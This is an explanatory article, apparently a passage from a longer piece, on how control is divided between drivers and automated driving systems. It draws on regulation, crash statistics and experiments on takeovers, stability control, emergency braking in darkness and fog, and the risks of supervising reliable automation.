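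Before it asks the driver to take over, the system has to check that the driver is available. It must detect at least two separate signs of this in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. If it doesn't, it warns the driver, and after at most 15 seconds it must give a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand. Unbuckling the seat belt or leaving the seat for more than a second also triggers one.

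A request then starts the following sequence:

| Time after the request | What the car must or may do |
|---|---|
| At once | Show a visual warning with a sound or vibration, stop films and other entertainment on its own screens, and keep driving |
| By 4 s | Make the warning stronger and add a vibration or similar signal that the driver can feel |
| From 10 s | Start a minimum-risk manoeuvre if the driver has not taken over |

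The car may start the manoeuvre sooner only after a severe failure. During the manoeuvre, it switches on the hazard lights and is meant to brake at no more than 4 m/s², about half the deceleration of hard braking on a dry road. It has to stop in the least risky place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder or may be its own lane, where a stationary car is a hazard. After stopping, it must not drive off again without input from the driver.

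During a takeover request, a driver can end the automation by holding the wheel if the system also confirms that they are attentive, for example by detecting that they are looking mainly at the road or the mirrors. The driver can instead override the automation by steering, braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. The attentiveness check is a clear improvement on HAVEit's signs, but a driver who has only just looked up can pass it before noticing a lorry in the next lane.

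The regulation requires the request to leave "sufficient time" for a safe transition, but doesn't set that time in seconds. When the system knows about the limit in advance, as with a motorway exit, the request has to come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it, even if the driver never responds. At a constant 100 km/h, the car travels 278 metres in the 10 seconds after the request and needs another 96 metres to stop at 4 m/s². The request therefore has to come at least 374 metres before the exit, or 524 metres at 130 km/h.

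Unexpected events rarely allow that much warning. For a top speed of 100 km/h, the regulation requires sensors that can detect objects at least 90 metres ahead, a distance the car covers in 3.2 seconds. Few distracted drivers could take over and respond properly in that time. But the car can stop in 77 metres by braking at 5 m/s², and the regulation requires the system to handle emergencies itself, including during a request for the driver to take over.

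Machine-only control therefore has to remain feasible until the driver has taken over or the car has stopped. If the driver is slow to take over, the result is an unnecessary stop instead of a crash. However, the regulation allows for the possibility that the system can no longer meet all its requirements after a severe failure.

After the handover, the car must not switch automatically to another system that continuously steers or controls the speed. It may only provide corrective steering that fades out as the driver gets used to the task. The driver therefore doesn't have to work out which assistance mode is active, but must go from doing none of the driving to almost all of it.

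### Which cars still rely on takeovers

By the end of 2026, BMW and Mercedes, the first carmakers to sell Level 3 systems in Europe, were both abandoning them for the time being, according to Autohaus' German trade report *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*. BMW does not offer Level 3 on the updated 7 Series because of weak demand, but it is still developing the technology (Padeanu, 2026, *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*).

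Mercedes has removed Level 3 from its new cars in the United States because the technology was too limited for real conditions, according to the Ukrainian report *Mercedes-Benz раптово відмовився від просунутого автопілота у нових авто в США* from Auto24. The company expects fully autonomous cars no earlier than 2030. Stellantis announced a Level 3 system in 2025 but shelved it before any customer could buy it.

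The last of these cases comes from 凤凰网's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026), a Chinese report. It cites an analysis that attributes the three companies' retreat to the limited conditions in which the systems work, their high cost and how rarely owners can use them. Carmakers also face more legal risk and more expensive testing, because part of the responsibility moves to them while the system is driving. These reasons don't include drivers failing to take over in time, but the takeover problem probably adds to the cost. A car that has to drive safely for at least 10 seconds after reaching its limits needs much of the backup equipment of a car that never needs a driver to take over.

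In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, as reported in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). According to a United Nations notice (2026), the draft, provisionally numbered Regulation 185, will count as adopted after six months unless enough countries object, which means late January 2027 at the earliest. Under a proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), Regulation 157 would no longer apply to lane keeping systems approved under the new rules.

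BMW and Mercedes are replacing Level 3 with more capable Level 2 systems, which still need the driver to watch the road. *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training* (King, 2026) describes one that Mercedes sells as "Level 2++". Drivers can nudge the car through awkward situations without switching the system off, so they share control with the machine instead of passing it back and forth as they would in a Level 3 car.

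Drivers still need to take over after this change. A Level 2 driver must be ready to intervene at any moment, and the car does not have to give a request first, so the time budget can be zero. In 2018 Carsten and Martens described Level 2 cars in which a steering wheel symbol turned from green to grey when the system stopped working properly, sometimes without a sound. The driver might notice only when the car began to drift.

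In an early HAVEit experiment, Flemisch and colleagues compared eight people driving a simulator manually with eight whose simulated car drove itself and asked them to take over when necessary. The second group had no serious trouble with the takeovers, and they responded especially fast when they could predict the system's limits. But when the system did not detect a sudden event, they reacted later than the manual drivers. None of these events became critical and the groups were very small, but the slower reactions came in the kind of situation that a Level 2 driver has to handle without a warning.

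## What do difficult driving conditions do to the range?

An emergency narrows the feasible range by leaving too little time. Darkness, bad weather and slippery roads also narrow it, by reducing tyre grip or the distance at which the driver or the sensors can detect a hazard. If conditions impair only the driver, the machine may be able to do more of the work, and if they impair only the machine, the driver has to do more. If they impair both, shifting control between them may not help, and the car has to slow down.

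### When the driver can't make the correction

Suppose a car enters a left-hand bend on a wet road and its rear starts to slide outwards. The driver can see the road and knows where the car should go. A skilled driver can catch some slides by steering into them, but the most direct correction is to brake a single wheel, and the brake pedal works on all four. Electronic stability control can brake one wheel at a time. It works roughly as follows, based on the legal definition in the US Code of Federal Regulations (2014):

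1. A sensor reads the angle of the steering wheel. From this and the car's speed, the computer calculates how fast the car should be turning.
2. Another sensor measures the yaw rate, which is how fast the car is actually rotating about its vertical axis. The computer also estimates how far the car is slipping sideways.
3. If the car is rotating too fast, its rear is sliding out. The computer brakes the outer front wheel, which pulls the nose back towards the outside of the bend.
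4. If the car is rotating too slowly, its front tyres are ploughing straight on. The computer brakes the inner rear wheel, which pulls the nose into the bend.
5. The computer keeps comparing the two rates and releases the brake when they agree.

At 72 km/h (20 metres per second) in a left-hand bend with a radius of 100 metres, the car should rotate at 20/100 = 0.2 radians per second, or about 11.5 degrees per second. The system would brake the right front wheel if the measured rate were 16 degrees per second, and the left rear wheel if it were 8.

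Electronic stability control uses mostly the same hardware as anti-lock brakes. According to *Electronic Stability Control* in the repair trade magazine FenderBender, the added software lets this hardware raise the pressure in each brake line independently, when before it could only respond to the driver's braking.

Stability control can't do the whole job either, because it uses the driver's steering as its target. It needs no camera or map, but if the driver steers towards a ditch, it helps the car go there. For a second or two, the driver has to choose the path and stability control has to keep the car on it. This resembles the difficult environment drawn earlier, where only 20% to 40% human control was feasible, although nobody has measured the percentages for a skid.

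The measured benefit of electronic stability control is large. *Updated Estimates of Fatality Reduction by Electronic Stability Control* (Kahane, 2014) compared fatal crashes in the last model years without the system and the first ones with it, for 59 car models and 54 models of pickup, SUV and van. To allow for different numbers of vehicles on the road, it used a control group of crashes that stability control could hardly affect, such as those in which another vehicle hit the car from behind.

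Cars without stability control had 353 fatal crashes that began with a rollover and 1,437 in the control group, or 24.6 rollovers per 100 control-group crashes. Cars with it had 98 and 986, or 9.9 per 100, a reduction of 59.5%.

| Type of fatal crash | Change in cars | Change in pickups, SUVs and vans |
|---|---|---|
| Rollover as the first event | −59.5% | −74.0% |
| All single-vehicle crashes, except those with pedestrians, cyclists or animals | −37.8% | −55.9% |
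| Multi-vehicle crashes in which the driver was at fault | −16.1% | −16.1% |
| Crashes with pedestrians or cyclists | No significant change | No significant change |

This pattern fits the mechanism, because a rollover usually begins when a car runs off the road, often after a skid, whereas most pedestrians are hit by cars still under directional control. If the newer cars had simply had more careful drivers, crashes with pedestrians should have fallen too.

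Webb (2025), in *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control*, looked at police-reported crashes of all severities from 2013 to 2015 and found a 47.7% lower risk of single-vehicle crashes that began with a rollover. Both evaluations covered all road surfaces, so these figures don't show how much the system helps on ice.

Kahane also notes that drivers are often unaware that stability control has intervened. The system works without a takeover request or handover, and a skid leaves no time for either.

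### When the machine loses its ability

In good conditions, the driver of HAVEit's prototype could choose any of its three modes. If a sensor degraded or the surroundings became too difficult, the machine could no longer do most of the driving, so the software withdrew the highly automated mode and the display stopped highlighting it. The driver could still switch between the other two modes.

In the earlier notation, M(s) no longer included low values of h, while H(s) was unchanged. Withdrawing a mode this way works only if the software detects that the sensor has degraded. A US investigation of Tesla concerns cases in which the software apparently failed to detect this.

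Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" is a driver assistance system that the driver must supervise. It relies on cameras alone because Tesla began removing radar in mid-2021. Tesla also introduced software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated. NHTSA opened an investigation into the system in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian (Fortune, 2024).

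By March 2026, NHTSA had identified nine crashes. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the software either failed to detect the poor visibility or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. In additional crashes identified through Tesla's responses, the system also lost track of or never detected a vehicle ahead. Tesla's analysis suggested that a later software update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

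NHTSA has moved the case to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million cars, a step that usually precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. In July 2026 the agency asked Tesla for material related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of Electrek's reporting. The document's title alone doesn't establish that radar would have prevented any of these crashes.

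Nine crashes among millions of cars can't give a crash rate, especially since NHTSA suspects that limits in Tesla's data led to under-reporting. Glare and fog also impair the supervising driver, so in some of these crashes both the driver and the machine may have been less able to drive. The late warnings are the clearest problem. A driver who learns of the machine's trouble just before impact has almost no time to respond, even if they could have driven safely through the same fog with ten seconds' notice.

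Rain can affect some driver-assistance functions more than others. In an older test by AAA, the American motoring organization, cars with automatic emergency braking approached a stopped vehicle at 35 mph (56 km/h) in simulated rain and hit it 33% of the time. Cars with lane-keeping assistance left their lane 69% of the time, according to FenderBender's *ADAS features can struggle to 'see' in bad weather*.

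### When darkness or ice affects both

Drivers have more trouble detecting pedestrians at night because their eyes are less sensitive to contrast in low light. Emergency braking systems also respond later and slow the car less in the dark. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested three 2023 SUVs at night with a dummy pedestrian on a crossing. Each car approached at 40 km/h, and the researchers varied the street lighting, the headlights and the dummy's clothing. The cars hit the dummy in 59% of 167 trials, but the rate differed greatly between models.

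| Car | Trials with a collision | Speed reduction, black clothing, low beams | Speed reduction, black clothing, high beams | Speed reduction, reflective strips, low beams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | 84% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 88% | 30% | 68% | 0% |
| Subaru Forester | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% in all but one trial |

The two columns for black clothing show results without street lighting, and the last column covers all lighting levels. High beams helped the Honda and the Mazda, as they would help a human driver.

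Reflective strips worn on the limbs and joints can extend the range at which drivers recognize a moving person in the dark, but shorten the range at which a car's software does. The Honda and the Mazda did not brake at all for a dummy wearing the strips, perhaps because the software no longer recognized the separate bright strips as a human shape.

AAA's *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025) also found that results with high-visibility clothing at night ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. In daylight, the cars avoided a dummy in the same clothing 95% of the time. AAA tested four cars from model years 2024 and 2025, again at 40 km/h. In the night tests that it compared with its 2019 study, the cars avoided the pedestrian 60% of the time, up from 0% in 2019. The technology has improved quickly, but a buyer can't assume that a particular car has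 the better version.

Poor performance in the dark may help explain why pedestrian emergency braking has only a modest benefit on real roads. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) found that it reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians and other non-motorists by 9%, while ordinary emergency braking reduced rear-end crashes by 49%. Neither track test put human drivers in the same situations, so their results don't show how often a driver would have stopped where the machine failed.

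Ice affects driver and machine alike because they use the same tyres. If a car can brake at only 1 m/s², a driver with a 1.5-second reaction time needs 117 metres to stop from 50 km/h. A machine that responds in 0.3 seconds needs 101 metres. The machine saves the same 17 metres on a dry road, where that halves the stopping distance, but on ice the reduction is only 14%.

Crash records are consistent with the arithmetic, which predicts that faster braking helps less on slippery roads. A later summary, PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, reports that cars with emergency braking were overrepresented among cars that hit the vehicle ahead on wintry or low-traction roads. The comparison doesn't measure how well the systems work, though, and cars with the equipment may be more common where it snows.

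### How fast can a car go in fog?

Suppose fog limits the view to 60 metres and the wet road allows braking at 4 m/s². A stationary car could be waiting just beyond the visible stretch, so the car must be able to stop within 60 metres. Solving the stopping-distance formula for speed gives:

v = a × (√(t² + 2D/a) − t)

Here D is the distance at which the driver or the machine detects the obstacle, a is the deceleration and t is the response time. If both detect the obstacle at 60 metres, the result is 16.7 metres per second (about 60 km/h) for a driver who responds in 1.5 seconds and 20.7 metres per second (about 75 km/h) for a machine that responds in 0.3 seconds. Between those speeds, only the machine can stop in time.

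The machine's advantage depends on that shared 60 metres. The table gives the highest safe speed for other distances, with the same braking.

| Distance at which the obstacle is detected | Driver, 1.5 s | Machine, 0.3 s |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 38 km/h | 52 km/h |
| 40 m | 46 km/h | 60 km/h |
| 60 m | 60 km/h | 75 km/h |
| 100 m | 82 km/h | 98 km/h |

If the driver can see 60 metres but the cameras detect the obstacle only at 30, the driver can safely go up to 60 km/h and the machine only up to 52. This reverses the earlier result, because between those speeds only the driver can stop in time. The two are equal when the machine detects the obstacle at about 40 metres. At 60 km/h, the machine's 1.2-second faster response means the car travels 20 metres less before braking, which makes up for the shorter detection distance.

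Radar can complicate the comparison because it may detect a lorry well beyond the visible stretch of road but miss something smaller. If the machine detects lorries at 100 metres but pedestrians at only 30, it can stop in time for a lorry at speeds up to 98 km/h, but for a pedestrian only up to 52 km/h. The lower limit applies on any road where pedestrians may be present.

These speeds are also upper limits under simple assumptions. A surprised driver may take longer than 1.5 seconds, and real emergency braking systems tend to take longer than 0.3 seconds. If the obstacle is an oncoming car instead of a stationary one, 60 metres is much too short for either speed.

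### Writing the limits down

The operational design domain states such limits as a list of conditions. A made-up example is "motorways with a central barrier, up to 95 km/h, in daylight, with visible lane markings and no heavy rain". UN Regulation 157 sets some outer limits of this kind for automated lane keeping, banning it on roads open to pedestrians and at speeds above 130 km/h.

Such a list describes only the machine's side of the range, the conditions in which the machine should be able to do its assigned share. A driver may be able to manage in conditions outside the list, or be unable to manage in conditions on it. The list also describes what the makers designed for, which may differ from how the system performs. In the night tests, whether the Honda's pedestrian braking system worked depended on which jacket the pedestrian wore.

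Some conditions are hard to define precisely. A car can't check a limit such as "no heavy rain" until someone defines heavy rain as a rate of rainfall or, better, as a measurable loss of sensor performance. The car then has to detect that it is about to leave its domain. If it can't, the written limit protects nobody, because a driver may assume that the system can still drive as long as it is running.

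Separate limits for each condition can also be misleading because the conditions interact. Suppose a domain allows speeds up to 98 km/h and detection distances down to 60 metres. The machine can handle 98 km/h with 100 metres of detection distance, or 75 km/h with 60 metres. But these limits also permit 98 km/h with only 60 metres, although the car needs 100 metres to stop from that speed. It would be safer to set a maximum speed for each detection distance, as in the machine's column of the fog table.

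### Choosing an easier situation

That column also shows how a car can reopen an empty range. Neither the driver nor the machine can clear the fog or improve the tyres' grip, but one of them can choose the speed. With 60 metres of sight for both and the same wet road:

| Speed | Driver needs | Machine needs | Who can stop within 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 km/h | 95 m | 68 m | Neither |
| 70 km/h | 76 m | 53 m | Machine only |
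| 55 km/h | 52 m | 34 m | Either |

At 80 km/h, no division of control between driver and machine is feasible for this task. Machine-only braking becomes feasible at 70 km/h, and at 55 km/h the driver can have a role again. Slowing down widens the range without any improvement in the sensors or the driver's skill.

Speed matters in skids too. In Webb's analysis, each extra mile per hour was associated with 4.7% higher odds of a crash that began with a rollover, among vehicles of the same type with the same stability control equipment. At that rate, an extra 10 mph corresponds to about 58% higher odds. The speeds were police estimates, but the direction of the effect is hardly in doubt.

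A larger gap to the vehicle ahead has a similar effect. If both vehicles travel at 80 km/h and brake equally hard, the one behind needs a gap at least as long as the distance it covers before it starts braking, which is 33 metres for the driver and 7 for the machine. At a gap of 25 metres only the machine can brake in time, and dropping back to 35 lets the driver do so too. On a slippery road the gap should be longer still, because the vehicle ahead may have better tyres.

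A driver can also make the situation easier by switching to high beams on an empty road at night, and a city can do so by lighting a crossing. In Kidd and Spivey's tests, though, the lighting helped some cars much more than others.

These choices take time. Slowing from 80 to 60 km/h at a gentle 2 m/s² takes 2.8 seconds and 54 metres. A car that starts to slow only when it enters the fog therefore covers almost its whole sight distance at speeds too high for the driver, and at first too high for the machine, so it has to slow down before it reaches the fog bank. The loose tyre in the first example came without warning, although a longer gap behind the lorry might have helped.

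Stopping removes the need to steer or brake, but it makes the car an obstacle. If the car stops in its lane in the same fog, a driver coming up behind at 80 km/h will see it from 60 metres away but need 95 metres to stop.

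## Can the middle of the range fail when both ends work?

Time pressure and bad weather shorten the feasible range from its ends. The loose tyre removes the human end, and low sun in the cameras removes the machine end. Flemisch and colleagues have proposed that the range can also fail in the middle, between manual driving and full automation, where the machine does almost all the driving and a human is supposed to watch it and step in. They call this region the unsafe valley of automation.

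If the middle fails while both ends work, the feasible range splits into two pieces, say 0 to 0.05 and 0.6 to 1, which a single unbroken bar can't show. This could happen because two sensible plans interfere with each other, or because people who only supervise lose the ability to intervene.

### Two good plans and one bad path

Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide approaches a stationary car of the same width on an otherwise empty road. The driver plans to pass it on the left, with 2.5 metres between the centres of the two cars. The machine plans to pass it on the right at the same distance. Either plan leaves 0.7 metres of clearance. If the software takes a weighted average of the two, the car's offset to the left is:

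offset = h × 2.5 + (1 − h) × (−2.5) = 2.5 × (2h − 1)

At h = 0.5 the offset is zero and the car drives straight into the obstacle. The centres have to be at least 1.8 metres apart, so the blend is safe only if h is at least 0.86 or at most 0.14. Every value in between causes a crash, although the driver and the machine would each have passed safely alone.

If both had chosen the left, one at 2 metres and the other at 3, any blend would have worked. Blending two safe paths fails only when an unsafe one lies between them. The same can happen with speed, for instance when a driver speeds up to merge ahead of a lorry, the machine slows down to merge behind it, and the blended speed leaves the car alongside.

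Comparing the two bars doesn't reveal this problem. The driver and the machine can each do their own share at every value of h, so the bars overlap across the whole scale. A designer also has to check that the two shares work together.

With force-feedback steering, the driver can push harder or give in, which moves h out of the gap. Software that blends commands electronically needs another way to do this. It could try to infer what the driver intends, but de Winter and colleagues point out that such predictions can never be perfect, so some conflicts will remain.

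There is little direct evidence of how often this causes crashes. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiment with hidden obstacles, drivers with force-feedback steering hit a few obstacles that were visible to both driver and automation. Conflicting plans may have caused those collisions, but the figures don't establish that.

Often the driver has no competing plan. In *Do you trust me?*, an experimenter in the back seat imitated an automated car and made an evasive manoeuvre when a hazard suddenly appeared. After only a couple of hours of driving on public roads, most drivers didn't intervene. Not intervening avoids a conflict, but it would be dangerous if the machine had chosen badly.

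### What supervision does to attention and skill

A driver who supervises a reliable car spends hours watching for something that hardly ever happens. In *Considering human/machine interactions*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf describe how this affects safety drivers, who sit in experimental automated cars to catch the cars' mistakes. People are bad at continuous monitoring, and because real emergencies are rare, they can easily dismiss a sign of danger as a false alarm. The errors that safety drivers notice get reported and fixed, so those that remain tend to be the hardest to notice.

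Skill may fade too, though the evidence is thinner. De Winter and colleagues describe a 1958 experiment in which people learned to keep a model aeroplane level and pointed straight ahead while disturbances pushed it off course. When they tried again after a break of one or two years, they did worse at first and took about 15 minutes to recover. That would be too slow for a driver who has a second or two to catch a swerving car. Studies of pilots are hard to interpret. In one simulator study, short-haul pilots flew better by hand than long-haul pilots, perhaps because they land more often, but the two groups flew different aircraft.

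The "lumberjack hypothesis" is that the better automation usually performs, the worse people cope when it fails. It is named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. The meta-analysis of 18 experiments that Jamieson and Skraaning criticised found support for it. De Winter and colleagues cite a driving experiment in which drivers left themselves less time before a collision after using automation that had always worked than after driving manually or using automation that worked half the time.

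### A bag in the road

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), the best-known test of supervision in a real car, reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) reanalyses, second by second, the 76 drivers from two of those experiments.

Each participant supervised a Volvo for 30 minutes as it followed another car at up to 70 km/h, while a safety driver in the back seat helped to simulate the automation. The experimenters had told participants that the system had limits and that they must intervene when necessary, giving objects in the lane as an example. Participants who looked away too often or for too long received reminders. The car ahead then swerved aside about 60 metres before a stationary object, either a rubbish bag or an inflatable car. The Volvo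 did not brake or warn the driver.

By the earlier formulas, a driver with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds would need about 53 metres to stop from 70 km/h and 45 metres to swerve 2 metres sideways. The participants had also glimpsed the object from about 206 metres away, before the car ahead hid it again. An alert person driving manually should therefore have been able to avoid it, if only narrowly, but 21 of the 76 drivers hit it.

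| Group | Drivers | Hit the object |
|---|---|---|
| Had to keep hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Could take hands off | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Met the inflatable car | 30 | 8 (27%) |
| Met the rubbish bag | 46 | 13 (28%) |
| Reported high trust in the automation | 46 | 21 (46%) |
| Reported medium or low trust | 30 | 0 |

Almost all of the drivers were looking at the road in the last two seconds. About half of those who crashed never steered, and none braked. Afterwards, 95% of those who crashed said that, despite the instructions, they had expected the car to deal with the object. They had seen the danger but hadn't realized that they had to act.

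Holding the wheel didn't help. Drivers who had to keep their hands on it began steering a median of 1.3 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.6 seconds for the others. Chance could easily explain the difference. Trust is harder to interpret because participants rated it after crashing or avoiding the object, which may have influenced their answers. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link between trust and outcome as an association. The study also had no manual-driving group, so the claim that manual drivers would have done better rests on the calculation.

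Practice with a reliable system may not solve the problem. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, participants repeatedly drove a partially automated car that worked well, and their trust rose slightly in the early sessions before levelling off. At the end of the last drive, the system failed. Two participants (9%) hit an obstacle, and 86% intervened only after the car had passed a speed limit sign without slowing enough.

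### Is it really a valley?

The Volvo alone would have hit the object every time. With a supervisor it hit the object 28% of the time, and a manual driver would probably have done better still. That is a slope, with more human control giving fewer crashes. To see where a valley could come from, suppose that a supervised car crashes only if the machine misses a hazard and the driver then misses it too:

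crashes = hazards the machine misses × share of those that the driver also misses

The 28% in the table below comes from the test track, and the other inputs are invented.

| Arrangement | Hazards missed by the machine, per 1,000 | Crashes per 1,000 hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Driver alone | Not applicable | 1 |
| Weak machine, supervised | 10 | 2.8 |
| Weak machine alone | 10 | 10 |
| Better machine alone | 0.5 | 0.5 |

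Manual driving has 1 crash, the weak machine with a supervisor has 2.8, and the better machine alone has 0.5, so the middle does worse than both ends. But this comparison uses two different machines. If a machine can handle a hazard alone, an inattentive supervisor does no harm unless they interfere. So for a single machine in a situation it can handle alone, lapses of attention can't make the middle fail, though conflicts between the human's and the machine's plans can.

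With these numbers, the formula predicts that supervised driving is worse than manual driving if the machine misses more than about 3.6 hazards per 1,000. Improving the machine helps less if it also makes the driver less watchful. If the machine missed only 2 hazards per 1,000 but the driver overlooked 70% of those, the car would crash 1.4 times per 1,000 hazards, more often than with the driver alone.

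A buyer choosing between real cars still faces a middle option that works less well than either end, since the supervised car on sale may have weaker automation than a driverless taxi. But it would be misleading to show this difference between cars as a gap in the range of control options for a single car.

### What happens on the road

Crash investigations confirm that supervision sometimes fails. Walter Huang died when his Tesla Model X drifted into a damaged motorway barrier with its driver assistance on. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that investigators cited both gaps in the system's design and Huang's over-reliance on it. Supervising drivers also failed to prevent the nine poor-visibility crashes in NHTSA's 2026 investigation of Tesla, though some may not have been able to see the hazard either.

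Such cases can't establish that performance dips in the middle of the range. For that, researchers would need to know whether supervised cars crash more per mile than similar cars that people drive manually on the same roads. De Winter and colleagues mention that carmakers reported almost 400 crashes involving automated driving technology in the United States between July 2021 and May 2022, but that count can't be used to measure risk without the distance driven.

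Some findings suggest that supervising automation does not always make people less alert. *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* reports that, when measured against a carefully chosen comparison condition, automation may not cause as much fatigue as online videos of sleeping drivers suggest. A driver who falls asleep in a Level 2 car might also have fallen asleep in an ordinary car and driven off the road. De Winter and colleagues add that automation can improve drivers' awareness of traffic if they are motivated to pay attention, because it reduces their manual work.

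Automatic emergency braking is a stronger counterexample. The human does nearly all the driving while the machine supervises, and the system cuts rear-end crashes by about half. Both contribute, so on any measure that covers the whole trip it falls between the ends of the scale. It works because a computer doesn't get bored and because drivers don't rely on it. Abbink, who co-wrote the de Winter article, remarks that nobody holds down the accelerator and trusts the emergency brake to stop the car.

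### Should drivers share control or trade it?

If supervision is the weak point, one remedy is to keep the driver steering all the time. In an article by de Winter and colleagues that grew out of ten years of classroom debates, Abbink defends this position and de Winter argues for trading control instead. They limit the dispute mostly to force-feedback steering.

Abbink blames the familiar problems of automation, such as inattention, fading skill and misplaced trust, on the decision to trade control between human and machine. A driver who feels through the wheel what the machine is about to do can notice its limits early and correct it without switching it off. One of his main pieces of evidence is a small simulator experiment by Flemisch and colleagues, in which only the drivers who were still steering stayed on the road when the automation failed. He accepts that trading works in airliners,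 but pilots have long training, a colleague beside them and usually more time, all of which drivers lack.

De Winter replies that shared steering achieves little in ordinary driving. In one simulator study on a narrow road, it reduced the average distance from the lane centre from 8.7 to 7.4 centimetres. Drivers also used the help to go faster, at 113 km/h instead of 106, which may have cancelled some of the benefit. He also doubts that sharing protects skill, because research suggests that physically guiding someone's movements doesn't help them learn and may hinder them. The forces can be too faint to feel when the machine steers as the driver intends, so the driver may not know whether the system is on. A driver who wants to steer differently has to wrestle with the wheel and may turn the system off for good.

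His best argument concerns emergencies. In a simulator experiment by Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues, automated steering either avoided a pedestrian or, to imitate a fault, steered into oncoming traffic. De Winter assumes that the automation works correctly in 99% of emergencies and makes this error in the other 1%. From the experimental results, he then estimates the collisions in 1,000 emergencies:

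| Who steers | Expected collisions |
|---|---|
| Automation alone, with the driver's wheel disconnected | 10 |
| Shared steering, strong guidance | 55 |
| Shared steering, weak guidance | 228 |

A driver who holds the wheel straight can make an otherwise sufficient swerve insufficient. But these figures assume automation that sees the pedestrian and picks the right path 99% of the time. Automation that reliable leaves the driver little to add. Abbink's case concerns less reliable automation, and he considers trading control the better choice once manufacturers trust their systems enough to accept responsibility for them.

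The two also disagree about whether emergency braking belongs in the debate. Abbink excludes it because it acts only when a human no longer can, and de Winter accuses him of excluding a counterexample by definition. Abbink's argument is stronger on lapses of attention, since nobody has to supervise emergency braking. But emergency braking is still a successful case of a machine taking full control, and nobody has shown that sharing control of the brakes would work as well.

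Petermeijer, the third author, accuses the other two of choosing evidence that suits them. In a track test he helped run, a car steered itself uncomfortably close to a parked car. Drivers who traded control had to take over completely, while those who shared it had to push against the wheel. Both are annoying, but the drivers preferred sharing. He also warns that drivers with both hands on the wheel may still be thinking about something else, as those on the Swedish test track may have been.

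He proposes dividing control according to how complex the surroundings are. Trading suits simple roads where the car can give plenty of warning or stop safely by itself. Sharing suits moderately complex roads, where errors come without warning. There, the middle of the scale would do better than either end, the opposite of a valley. In the most complex traffic, the human should drive. The curves behind this proposal are hypothetical, and de Winter and colleagues expected them to move as the technology improved. Driverless taxis now carry passengers through city traffic, so the curves have moved a long way since 2022.

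### The 2026 comparison

Few experiments have directly compared sharing and trading control. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues did so with 24 people aged 23 to 36, who wore virtual reality headsets and held a force-feedback steering wheel. The simulated car travelled at 50 km/h on a two-lane road and repeatedly had to overtake slower traffic while other vehicles came towards it. Participants could steer but not brake.

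After one manual drive, each person did four drives with shared control and four with traded control, in random order. Under shared control, the driver and the machine could both turn the wheel at any time. Under traded control, a driver who applied more than 0.2 newton-metres of torque got full control, and the machine began to take it back after the torque had stayed below that level for a second. During every automated drive, the car began to steer towards a motorcyclist without warning.

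Sharing did better than trading on several measures. With trading, drivers took longer to react (by 1.33 standard deviations), used more force, and came closer in time to a collision. The two modes didn't differ clearly in how smoothly the car moved or how much the driver and the machine steered against each other. The reaction times need some caution because the experimenters started timing when opposing forces began in one mode and when authority was transferred in the other. Participants also tended to report more control and better cooperation with sharing, though these comparisons were exploratory.

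George and colleagues had expected people who reacted quickly to feel more in control, but slower reactions went with higher ratings of control. Perhaps drivers who felt in control became complacent. The researchers doubt this because sharing control produced both faster reactions and higher ratings. But their analysis had already accounted for the difference between the modes, so complacency could still explain the pattern within each mode. They also suggest that a late reaction needs a bigger correction, which may make drivers feel more in control.

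It could also be a fluke. The researchers tested 15 predicted links between behaviour and ratings and confirmed only one, that drivers who had to fight the wheel felt less understood by the car. At the usual 5% threshold, 15 tests would produce an average of 0.75 significant results by chance alone. Either way, a driver's feeling of control is a poor guide to whether they can intervene in time.

The experiment suggests that, for an alert driver with an unreliable machine, sharing control is better than this simple form of trading. Trading with an early takeover request might have done better. The experiment doesn't test the valley itself, because nobody had a chance to grow bored or learn to trust the system. Each drive lasted under two minutes, the participants knew the system might fail, and it failed every time.

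### Human limit or bad design?

Weak driver monitoring can't be the whole explanation. On the Swedish test track, reminders kept people's eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and more than a quarter still crashed. A camera that checks where a driver is looking would have passed nearly all of them. Bloomfield and colleagues cite a similar case study in healthcare, in which automation led people to make errors even though they stayed vigilant, followed the instructions and reported that they didn't trust it.

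Design still strongly affects how well drivers supervise the car. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers who ignored reminders to watch the road then had to hold the wheel. This requirement led to more successful interventions when the car drifted out of its lane without warning. The researchers also suggest that drivers may stay more engaged if the lane keeping is less precise. However, less precise lane keeping also creates more errors for the driver to catch.

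In *Unsafe At Any Level*, Canellas and Haga (2020) place some of the blame on the official levels of automation, which they argue are a liability for design and regulation. A level that makes the driver responsible for catching every error does not establish that people can do so.

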